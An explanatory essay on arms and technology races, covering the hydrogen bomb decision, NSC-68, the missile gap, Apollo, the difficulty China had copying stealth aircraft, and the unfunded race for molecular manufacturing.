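American scientists had been thinking since 1942 about a weapon much more powerful than the atomic bomb, which they called the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. The designers expected also to need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors. Deuterium was cheap, and once it was burning there was no obvious limit to the size of the explosion.

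Work on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, had low priority until Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, then called for an all-out effort to build it, as did the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. The Commission asked for advice from a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

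The General Advisory Committee (1949) met at the end of October, and all eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. But only a test explosion would show whether a design worked, and the programme might need many tests. Making tritium would also take up reactor capacity that could otherwise be used to make plutonium.

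The military gain looked doubtful too. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful damages about 100 times the area, and very few targets were that large. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that the main advantage would be psychological.

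The committee objected mainly on moral grounds, because using the Super would kill vast numbers of civilians. Six members wrote that it "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

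Cost played little part in this. In the same report, the committee urged the Commission to produce more bomb material and not to reject new plants for being expensive.

McMahon replied in a letter to Truman (1949). He thought the scientists contradicted themselves. If the Super could do no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was a new kind of weapon, it could hardly be militarily worthless. By his figures, one large Super could devastate as much ground as 143 atomic bombs. He conceded that only two or three Soviet cities were big enough to justify one, but argued that using Supers there would free ordinary bombs for airfields and smaller targets. He estimated that development would cost $200–300 million, less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project did. He considered a pledge without inspection worthless, and saw little use in detecting a Soviet test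 if the United States was by then far behind.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and argued that American restraint would not prevent another country from building it. Strauss (1949) told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to refrain from building it on moral grounds.

The two sides' underlying disagreement was about how much harm coming second would do, which is the yearly penalty in the worked model. The scientists thought the harm would be small because the United States could still destroy Soviet cities with atomic bombs. McMahon thought the country might not survive. The Joint Chiefs had the stronger case on whether the Soviet Union would hold back, since Soviet physicists were already working on hydrogen bomb designs by 1948, but that does not settle how much an American lead was worth.

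The commissioners voted three to two against developing the Super for the time being. Before the Soviet test, that vote would probably have settled the question. But McMahon's committee was now determined to have the weapon, and a senator had mentioned it on television, so by January the newspapers were covering it widely. On 31 January 1950, Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense took a recommendation to the White House. Lilienthal objected that the country was relying too heavily on weapons of mass destruction. Truman replied that Soviet behaviour left him no choice, and the meeting ended after about ten minutes. In his public statement (1950), Truman said he had told the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

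The decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb was inexpensive at first. Truman had approved a study of whether the weapon could work, and even the Joint Chiefs had not asked for a crash programme. An Atomic Energy Commission analyst had estimated that reactors to make enough tritium for tests might cost $150 million. The cost rose once production began. The Savannah River plant, which made tritium and plutonium, cost more than $1 billion to build.

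The design that Teller was promoting in 1949 did not work. He and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one early in 1951, and the United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952. Only nine months later, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but it did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955, so the American lead was at most three years. Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisory committee had been basically right. The United States tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb in 1952, powerful enough to destroy most targets, so it could probably have waited safely for a Soviet test and then caught up.

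### NSC-68 and the Korean War

The Soviet atomic bomb led Truman to approve work on the hydrogen bomb, but not to raise the ceiling on defence spending. He still requested about $13 billion for the year beginning in July 1950. But when he approved the hydrogen bomb work, he also ordered a review of national strategy, which became the policy paper *NSC 68*.

Paul Nitze, head of policy planning at the State Department, led the drafting of NSC 68. The paper described a Soviet Union bent on dominating the world, which might have 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough to make a surprise attack tempting. The American atomic monopoly, which had made up for weak armies, was gone. NSC 68 rejected isolation and preventive war, and argued that carrying on as before would leave the United States steadily weaker. It called for a rapid build-up of conventional and atomic forces, with more aid to allies and better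 civil defence. George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor, had argued in 1948 for a steady level of strength that the country could keep up indefinitely, because nobody could predict the year of greatest danger.

NSC-68 gave no total cost. Nitze privately expected about $40 billion a year, three times the existing budget. NSC-68 argued that the economy could bear it, because Americans had armed on a huge scale during the Second World War while their living standards rose.

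When NSC 68 reached Truman in April 1950, he neither approved nor rejected it. He was trying to restrain defence spending, and the plan would have forced him to raise taxes or cut other programmes. But rejecting it would have exposed him to the charge of being soft on communism. He asked for a cost estimate, which also gained him time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

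North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, before Truman had decided whether to approve NSC 68. According to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, he and his advisers held the Soviet Union responsible and feared it might attack elsewhere, especially in Western Europe. Truman signed the paper in September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC 68* says that the $13 billion request for that financial year grew to $58 billion.

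Actual spending rose more slowly, because factories and training camps needed time to use the money. Defence spending was about $14 billion in the year to June 1950, then $24 billion, $46 billion and $53 billion in the next three years. As a share of GDP, it rose from about 5 per cent to almost 14 per cent.

Over those three years the United States spent about $80 billion more on defence than it would have at the 1950 rate. About $30 billion of that paid for the Korean War, and the remaining $50 billion paid for the wider rearmament that Truman had been unwilling to approve in the spring.

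He still disliked deficits, but Congress would now accept much higher taxes. It raised them heavily, and the government ran a surplus of about $6 billion in the first year of the war. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham notes that the language about the Soviet threat in NSC-68 was not new. Officials had been making much the same case since 1948, but they got the money only after an invasion.

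Spending fell after the armistice in 1953, but only to a little over $40 billion, three times the level before the war. By then the United States had stationed divisions in Germany and promised to keep them there. The armed services and their suppliers had also grown, and had more to lose from cuts.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and on 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Americans concluded that Soviet rockets could reach them. A month later a panel of outside experts warned President Dwight Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the country would soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. The panel proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters.

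Eisenhower rejected most of this. He sped up the missile programmes and made them more secure, but he shared Truman's fear that heavy military spending would weaken the economy. He also had photographs from U-2 spy planes, which showed no sign of a large Soviet missile force. Total defence spending rose from about $45 billion in 1957 to $48 billion in 1960, which barely kept up with inflation.

Eisenhower could not publish the photographs, and official estimates still allowed for hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which he won.

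The missile gap favoured the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later wrote that in 1961 the Soviet Union had four operational intercontinental missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40. Khrushchev had decided in 1958 not to build a large force of the clumsy first-generation missiles. His bluff helped him somewhat in diplomacy, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles.

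By the autumn of 1961 American officials knew that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist, and said so publicly, but the American build-up continued. Kennedy had already added about $6 billion to the defence budget that year, roughly half of it because of a new crisis over Berlin, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had wanted many more, while some White House advisers thought 450 would be enough. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, reportedly told them that 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". Fear of a Soviet lead had helped to start the programme, but pressure from the Air Force and its supporters in Congress kept it large.

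### Apollo

Sputnik also led Congress to create NASA, the civilian space agency, in 1958. Its budget grew quickly from almost nothing, but Eisenhower saw no good reason to send people to the Moon. In December 1960 a panel of scientists told him a landing would cost $26–38 billion, and he refused to pay for it. Kennedy was cautious at first. In March 1961 he gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft that would use them.

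On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later US-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's forces quickly defeated them. Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket designer, recommended a Moon landing because it was difficult. It needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter little. The Soviet Union could have used that lead to reach a cheaper goal first, such as a small space station. On this reasoning, the high price of the landing was an advantage to the richer country.

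Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May. James Webb, the head of NASA, put the cost at about $20 billion, and Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion. (Webb had earlier been Truman's budget director, and in 1948 it was his job to pass on the $14.4 billion limit to Forrestal.)

| Year to June | Space agency spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | $0.09 billion | 0.1 per cent |
| 1961 | $0.74 billion | 0.9 per cent |
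| 1963 | $2.6 billion | 2.3 per cent |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4 per cent |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3 per cent |
| 1971 | $3.4 billion | 1.6 per cent |

At its peak, NASA spent about three-quarters of one per cent of GDP. Apollo took roughly half of that, about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year.

In November 1962 Kennedy privately told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that only the hope of beating the Soviet Union justified such spending. He was already looking for a way to reduce the burden, and in September 1963 he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech at the United Nations. Congress cut NASA's next budget request from $5.7 billion to $5.1 billion.

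By the time Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, NASA's annual spending had fallen by more than a quarter. Some of this fall was bound to happen, since NASA had already built its launch sites and paid for most of the development. But it had also failed to win support for its later plans. The war in Vietnam and new social programmes were competing for money, and American astronauts had clearly pulled ahead of Soviet ones. In 1968 NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets, and after the first landings it cancelled three planned missions.

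The Soviet government did not approve a Moon landing programme until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, so until then the United States had been racing alone. Leading Soviet designers were also feuding and running competing projects. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the Moon rocket, died in 1966. The Americans tested their rocket's whole first stage on the ground, but to save time and money, Korolev's bureau never built a stand for such tests. All four launches of the Soviet rocket, between 1969 and 1972, failed, and one of them wrecked the launch pad 17 days before the American landing. According to figures published later, the programme cost under 5 billion roubles, a good deal less than Apollo at any plausible exchange rate.

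The Soviet Union dropped its Moon landing project in 1974. Unlike a state that is behind in weapons, it could safely give up. Coming second would have brought little prestige and no security, so there was little reason to pay for it. Half a century later, no country other than the United States had landed people on the Moon.

### Was it the threat or the price?

The threat alone did not set the budget. The Soviet atomic test meant that American cities would one day be at risk, which the fighting in Korea did not, yet the invasion of South Korea released more money. After the test, Truman agreed to a hydrogen bomb whose development was expected to cost about 2 per cent of one year's defence budget, and he kept his ceiling on everything else. Price still limited which responses to the Soviet bomb he was willing to consider.

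Cheaper technology does not explain any of the large increases in spending. Rearmament cost no less in September 1950 than in April, when Truman would not commit to it. The rough cost estimates for a Moon landing fell somewhat between December 1960 and May 1961, but nobody had found a cheaper way to get there.

The claim that threats released American money should be tested against what governments believed at the time about their rival's strength, because it can never be wrong if whatever came just before an increase counts as a threat. The claim does less well on that test. Eisenhower had the best information about Soviet missiles and held the budget down, while Kennedy campaigned for more with worse information. American officials learned little about Soviet rockets from Gagarin's flight, but it changed how the rest of the world saw the United States, and Kennedy thought that image was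 worth $20 billion. Prestige has to count as a reason in its own right, because a Moon landing promised no decisive military advantage.

Service rivalry and industry pressure explain the timing poorly. In 1948 the services wanted twice as much as Truman would give them, but they did not get it until two years later, and aircraft makers had supporters in Congress throughout. These pressures do help explain why budgets stayed high after Korea and why the United States built so many Minuteman missiles, but their influence had limits. Congress cut Apollo even though the program employed about 400,000 people at its peak, spread across many states.

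Elections could favour either restraint or spending. Truman won in 1948 while defending a tight budget, whereas Kennedy gained from promising to close the missile gap. In a Gallup poll in May 1961, 58 per cent opposed spending the $40 billion that the pollsters said a Moon landing might cost. But presidents feared being blamed for a visible defeat, which may be why events the public could see led to so much more spending than intelligence reports did. When the Soviet Union secretly decided in 1964 to race for the Moon, NASA received no extra money, and its appropriations peaked that year and then began to fall.

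## Stealth aircraft: a lead that stayed expensive to copy

Enriched uranium became cheap after several decades, but stealth aircraft have stayed expensive to copy. The United States put the first one, the F-117, into service in 1983, and no other country had one in service for almost 34 years. China was the second country to do so, and it seems to have saved little by following, even though it stole a great many American documents.

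### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. A stealth aircraft returns a very weak echo, mainly because its surfaces and edges reflect the waves away from the radar. Special materials absorb some of the rest. Mason Carpenter, a retired US Air Force colonel, told the magazine Aerospace America that shape provides roughly 85 per cent of the effect and coatings the other 15.

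The distance R at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows with the fourth root of its radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly it reflects:

R ∝ σ^(1/4).

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16 per cent. A thousandfold reduction shortens the range by a factor of about 5.6, which shrinks the area one radar can cover by a factor of about 32. Stealth is therefore worth having only if the reduction is very large, and small faults in construction can spoil it. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch are enough, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

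The theory behind stealth aircraft was public. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force translated it in 1971, and Lockheed engineers used it in a computer program that predicted the radar echo from a shape made of flat panels. The shape with the weakest echo was so bad aerodynamically that Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most famous aircraft designer, thought it would never fly. It flew only because a computer constantly adjusted the controls, using software that drew on more than twenty years of work on automatic flight control. The Soviet Union had the equations first but had no comparable experience with automatic flight control.

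### What stealth cost and how long the lead lasted

Lockheed won the contract for the F-117 in November 1978 and had it in service less than five years later, partly by adapting engines and flight controls from existing fighters. Later stealth aircraft took much longer and cost far more.

| Aircraft | In service | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 attack aircraft (United States) | October 1983 | $6.6 billion for 59, or $111 million each |
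| B-2 bomber (United States) | April 1997 | $45 billion for 21, or $2.1 billion each |
| F-22 fighter (United States) | December 2005 | $67 billion for 187, or $360 million each; $143 million each without development |
| F-35 fighter (United States) | July 2015 | $80 million each for the commonest version, without development |
| J-20 fighter (China) | September 2017 | $30–120 million each, without development |
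| Su-57 fighter (Russia) | December 2020 | Under $100 million each, without development |

The Chinese and Russian prices are outside estimates, which CSIS's *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?* collected before the Su-57 entered service. No reliable public figure exists for what either country spent on development.

By these dates the American lead was almost 34 years over China and 37 over Russia, compared with 34 months for *Dreadnought*. (Asia Times' *The Myth of Russia and China's Peer Stealth Threat* (2025) puts the lead over China at more than four decades, which is too long.) The United States also got some use out of its lead in 1991, when F-117s bombed Baghdad, one of the most heavily defended cities in the world, without losing an aircraft.

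But 34 years overstates how hard stealth was to copy. The Air Force kept the F-117 secret until 1988. The Soviet Union broke up three years later, leaving Russia short of money, and China did not begin work on a stealth fighter until the late 1990s. If only fighters count, the American lead was just under 12 years. China's development time is better evidence of the difficulty than the length of the lead. China needed about twenty years, much the same as the United States had spent on the F-22, even though it could study a finished American example.

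### Why stolen plans were not enough

Many scholars of international relations assume that a rising state can catch up cheaply by copying. Andrea and Mauro Gilli ask why any state would then pay to innovate when it could wait for another state to do it. States that wait for this reason are playing the waiting game in the preemption model.

They argue that copying is cheap only if the leader's knowledge spreads easily and the follower already has the industry to use it. Growing complexity has made both conditions less likely. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of parts, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000. With 500 parts, about 125,000 pairs could interfere with each other, and with 300,000 parts, 45 billion could. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million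 in the F-22.

Engineers find such problems by building and testing, and they never write down much of what they learn. Someone with thirty years in manufacturing may see at once that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. The knowledge is also spread across too many people for any one of them to pass it all on. Gernot Zippe could rebuild his centrifuge in Virginia largely from what he knew, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and a defector could have supplied only a fraction of their combined knowledge.

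Even the state that first had such knowledge can lose it. Gilli and Gilli describe Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. Nearly everyone who had made it in the 1980s had retired or left, and the United States spent ten years and more than $90 million learning to make it again.

China had many opportunities to learn from others. Between 2007 and 2011 its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. It also obtained the wreck of an F-117, hired former Western engineers and built Russian fighters under licence. Yet the Gillis found that the J-20 was too easy to detect from the side and rear, and that its engines were too weak. China spent about $22 billion from 2010 to 2015 on developing its own fighter engine, and one of the engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. As the Gillis point out in The Diplomat's *China's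 Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

They also estimated that China had saved 14 to 20 per cent, comparing a J-20 at $100–120 million with an F-22 at $143 million, though those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. Lower Chinese wages may explain much of the difference in price. On these figures, the saving would usually be less than the roughly 29 per cent at which following became the better choice in the preemption model. But the estimate depends heavily on the J-20's price. If it cost $30 million, the bottom of the range that CSIS gives, the saving would be nearly 80 per cent.

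### Is the battleship a fair comparison?

The Gillis contrast China's difficulties with Germany's effort to match *Dreadnought*, which by their count took three to five years. German firms could apply what they already knew about steel and explosives. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.3 per cent of German shells and 2.45 per cent of British ones hitting. China took far longer, although it knew more of its rival's secrets and its economy was growing much faster than Germany's had.

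Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth needed new research. He thinks precision-guided weapons are a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. He adds that ballistic and cruise missiles are within reach of many industrial countries, so complexity does not keep every advanced weapon from being copied.

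The two followers also started from very different positions. In 1906 Germany was already building battleships and making some of the best armour in the world. In the 1990s China had experience producing only Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference between Germany's five years and China's twenty must come from these starting positions, but two cases are too few to separate their effect from that of complexity.

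The Gillis' evidence from richer countries is more convincing. Japan led the world in many areas of high technology in the 1980s and had built weapons jointly with the United States for decades. Its F-2 fighter was still no better than the American F-16 it was derived from, and cost at least twice as much. In 2017, only six years after F-22 production had stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion, or about $52 million for each of the 194 aircraft it considered, on top of the price of the aircraft. Some of that money would have gone on replacing lost suppliers and outdated parts, but the United States was copying its own aircraft and had full access to the plans.

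### China since 2019

When the Gillis published their article, China had few J-20s. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, reports Western estimates of about 50 at the end of 2019 and an estimate of around 500 by the middle of 2026. RUSI, a British defence research institute, thinks China is building about 120 a year and could have 1,000 in service by 2030. Observers had counted only about 300 in the autumn of 2025, which does not quite fit these estimates. Even 300 is well above the United States' 185 F-22s, of which 143 are in combat units.

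China has also become the second country with a stealth fighter that can fly from aircraft carriers, according to *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026). The Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian research institute, describes photographs of two Chinese designs for a more advanced generation of fighter. In March 2025, about three months after the first pictures appeared, the United States chose Boeing to build its own next fighter. China is no longer decades behind, although prototypes can take many years to enter service.

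Engines are still a weak point. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) notes that the improved J-20A had versions of the older Chinese engine when it appeared in rehearsals for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026. The more powerful engine that China has been developing for the aircraft flew on a prototype in 2023, but it is unclear how many aircraft in service have it. Balestrieri adds that Chinese pilots trail American ones, and that China last fought a war in 1979.

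So the Gillis were right that China could not take a short cut to matching the F-22, but the lead has proved less secure than their article suggested. Most of China's spending went into building an industry, which it did not have to build again for the next aircraft. A follower that has built such an industry may close the gap quickly, even after looking hopelessly slow for twenty years.

Theft probably helped more as that industry improved. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014), testimony to a commission that advises Congress, attributes the improved quality of Chinese weapons to foreign technology, some of it stolen, combined with China's own manufacturing ability. The Gillis accept that espionage helps, but argued in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) that China would still face long and expensive trial and error. Both views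 can be right, because a stolen design that Chinese factories could not use in 2009 might have been useful ten years later if it was not yet out of date.

### Countering stealth without copying it

A rival can reduce the value of American stealth aircraft without building its own, by using radars with wavelengths of a metre or more. Shaping an aircraft hides it best from the shorter waves that missile guidance radars normally use. It is much less effective against the longer waves, which are about the size of a tail fin or the edge of a wing. These radars can reveal that a stealth aircraft is coming, though they usually cannot locate it precisely enough to guide a missile. Simply adding more radars is a poor alternative, since a thousandfold drop in radar cross-section would require about 32 times as many to cover the same area.

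In March 1999 a Serbian unit shot down an F-117 with a Soviet missile system designed around 1960. The unit first detected the aircraft with an old long-wave radar, and the Americans' predictable flight routes made its task easier. The United States never lost another F-117 to enemy fire. Stealth still worked against weaker opponents in June 2025, when B-2s bombed Iranian enrichment plants and all returned safely, although Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences.

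Rivals can also attack what stealth aircraft depend on. A fighter needs a runway or a carrier, and over the Pacific it usually needs tankers to refuel it in the air. A missile aimed at an airfield does not have to find a stealth aircraft in flight. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) describes how China has concentrated on keeping American forces, particularly carriers, away from its mainland, while Iran and North Korea have invested in missiles, cyber weapons and electronic warfare. CSIS notes that the J-20 could itself use long-range missiles against tankers and surveillance aircraft. It could do that without being as good as an F-22, so the Gillis may have judged China by a higher standard than it needs to meet.

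They reply that a countermeasure can only cancel an opponent's advantage. A state that wants to use force far from home still needs its own advanced aircraft, ships and submarines. This answer works for a country with global ambitions, but a country that mainly wants to keep the Americans out of nearby waters can manage with much less. In the preemption model, a cheap countermeasure lowers M, the yearly benefit of having the technology alone, even if the technology stays expensive to copy. The leader can then remain the only owner for decades but have a real advantage for a much shorter time.

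### What keeps the follower's saving small

A leader's success saves followers little when people already expected the technology to be possible. The F-117 removed much less doubt than Hiroshima, which had settled the main question about the atomic bomb by showing that it worked. The theory behind stealth had been in print for two decades, and the difficulty lay in building the aircraft.

The quality of the copy also matters. A crude atomic bomb can still destroy a city, but a weapon that has to beat the leader's own version, such as a fighter, must be nearly as good. If a fighter's radar cross-section is ten times its opponent's, radar can detect it from about 1.8 times as far away, and it may be shot down before its pilot sees the other aircraft. The last improvements are also the most expensive. The Gillis cite an estimate that the final 10 per cent of performance takes 40 per cent of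 the money on most projects.

Followers save more when they can borrow technology from civilian industry. In the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce was producing an excellent aircraft engine within a year of starting work on it. Stealth technology has no comparable civilian source, so general economic progress does little to lower its price. Followers can sometimes buy what they lack. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to copy them. In the early 1980s, it bought better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

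Manufacturing experience is much harder to acquire than drawings. A stolen AI model runs as well as the original, but a country with the complete drawings of a fighter still has to learn how to make one. China could hire individual engineers from Western companies, but it would have needed whole teams, along with their suppliers and test equipment.

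## Molecular manufacturing: a race that was predicted and never funded

Somebody eventually built every technology described so far. Germany held back from the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union gave up on the Moon, but historians study those decisions largely because another country went ahead. Looking only at technologies that were built creates a selection bias. If scientists told governments about twenty technologies that might let them dominate rivals, and governments funded five, anyone who studied only those five would conclude that governments always fund such technologies.

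One correction is to look for a technology that informed people expected states to race for but that no state is known to have funded seriously. Molecular manufacturing is a well-documented example. Its advocates predicted that the first state to acquire it would be able to dominate all the others. Governments spent tens of billions of dollars on other research labeled nanotechnology, but almost nothing on molecular manufacturing.

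### What Drexler proposed

The American engineer Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed using machines to guide molecules into place, whereas chemists usually let them meet at random in a liquid. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes the desktop "nanofactory" he had in mind. It would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Tiny motors and gears would bring the molecules together so that they bonded in the right places, building up an object specified by a computer file. Drexler calculated that a nanofactory could make a one-kilogram object in less than three hours, and that such factories could double their own number just as quickly.

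The speed depends on making the tools very small. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, explained why. Chris Phoenix was a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that studied the technology's risks. He began with a scanning probe microscope, a laboratory instrument that can move single atoms with a fine tip. It weighs about 2 kilograms and might place ten carbon atoms a second, each weighing 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. To place its own weight in atoms it would need

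2 / (10 × 2 × 10⁻²⁶) = 10²⁵ seconds,

or about 300 million billion years. A tool one-tenth the size has a thousandth of the mass and can move about ten times as fast, so it needs only a ten-thousandth of the time. A tool a million times smaller would need about ten seconds. (Phoenix's own answer was 100 seconds, apparently through a slip, but he thought even 10,000 would be fast enough to be useful.)

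If the tools can also build more tools, output grows exponentially. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix points out that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month if the raw materials lasted.

### Why advocates expected a race

The United States got little military use from its four-year atomic monopoly because it was slow to build an arsenal. Self-copying factories would remove that delay. If two states' forces both double every d hours, and one state starts t hours before the other, its forces are larger by a factor of

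2^(t/d).

If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, as in one of the examples from Fearon's model, and forces double every day, a head start of 38 hours would be enough. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) considers factories that copy themselves in 15 minutes, which would cut the necessary head start to 24 minutes. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, concluded that no country could risk any delay once a hostile rival had begun to build. The race would slow when both sides ran short of materials and energy, but he did not think this would make them safe. By then their forces would be mixed together in the oceans and in space, where whichever side struck first would have an advantage.

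The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology gave similar warnings. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix argued that no country could safely let a competitor control the technology, and that a temporary lead would tempt the leading country to attack. He later suggested that a country might destroy a rival's technological base to stop it from catching up, which is the preventive war that Bas and Coe modelled.

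Phoenix also estimated that in 2003 a successful programme might take several years and cost billions of dollars. Ten years later it might cost only $100 million, because microscopes, chemical techniques and computer simulations were all improving. Many companies and countries could afford that. If "billions" meant $3 billion, the price would halve about every two years, as in the basic preemption example.

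The predicted dates varied more. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online essay, recalls that Drexler expected the first assemblers within 30 years. Mike Treder, the Center's executive director, was the most confident, in *A Time to Prepare* (2005).

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | By about 2016 |
| Gubrud | 1997 | Possibly in the first few decades of the century |
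| Phoenix | 2003 | Between about 2013 and 2033 |
| Treder | 2005 | Likely by 2015, almost certainly by 2020 |
| Phoenix | 2014 | As little as ten years after a government started a crash programme |

Phoenix had become less optimistic by 2014. His earlier figures implied that the technology would be within reach of a large company by then, but he now thought a government would need at least a decade to develop it.

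Gubrud was more cautious about the race itself. He thought the cost of the technology was "probably a steep function of its earliness", so the United States would have to pay a great deal for a lead of a few years, and countries that could not afford a Manhattan Project might still develop it soon afterwards. The leader would have only those years to decide whether to use its advantage to stop any rival from catching up. Gubrud doubted that a democracy would attack a nuclear-armed country in that time, so he expected several countries to end up with the technology. He also thought a race would begin only when success looked about five years away. Until then, without a threat like the one behind the atomic bomb, sceptics would win the argument and researchers would have to justify their budgets with quick results.

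### What governments paid for

Gubrud was right about the budgets. In 2000 the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. (A nanometre is about the width of ten hydrogen atoms.) According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the government spent about $20.9 billion through it between 2001 and 2015, peaking at $1.9 billion in 2010. Most of this went on basic research. By then, nanotechnology had improved products such as computer chips, stain-resistant clothing and sunscreen.

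Phoenix estimated in 2014 that the world was spending about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing, not counting any secret programmes. The NNI's budget was about 1,500 times as large. His figure depends on what is counted, since some ordinary research, such as folding DNA into chosen shapes, might help. Open Philanthropy also found no focused effort to develop the technology. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes it, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013.

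Some members of Congress seem to have thought they were funding something more ambitious. *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, a 2005 editorial in *The New Atlantis*, quotes legislators from both parties who, while debating the 2003 nanotechnology law, praised the idea of building things atom by atom. The editors complained that virtually all the money had gone into much more mundane research.

The same law required a review of whether such manufacturing was feasible, and Phoenix presented his ideas to the reviewers. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient these systems might become, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. No large programme followed. Britain did slightly more. Its government funded a project that asked scientists to get as close as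 they could to building products atom by atom, according to ScienceBlog's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotech Policy Gap*.

In 2023 a Foresight Institute workshop was still drawing up a shortlist of possible designs (Foresight Institute, 2023). Ordinary nanotechnology continued to receive money, although the president's request for the National Nanotechnology Initiative fell from a record $2.2 billion for 2025 (*NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*) to $1.45 billion for 2026.

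### Why nobody paid for a crash programme

Ignorance is not a good explanation for why the race was never funded. *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (Nelson and Shipbaugh, 1995) examined the idea for the research institute RAND. *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (Vandermolen, 2006), written by a US Navy officer, discussed the technology's dangers in a professional military journal.

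On Phoenix's figures, the expected fall in costs was too weak a reason for governments to wait. If a $3 billion price halves every two years and the interest rate is 5 per cent, waiting one year saves about $1 billion. Phoenix thought even the first products would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. At that interest rate, $200 billion is equivalent to $10 billion a year, so a government that saw more than about a 10 per cent chance of success should have gone ahead in 2003. By 2013, with the price at $100 million, a chance of about 0.3 per cent would have been enough. These calculations leave out any military advantage. Governments that still didn't fund the work must have thought success extremely unlikely, or rejected Phoenix's figures.

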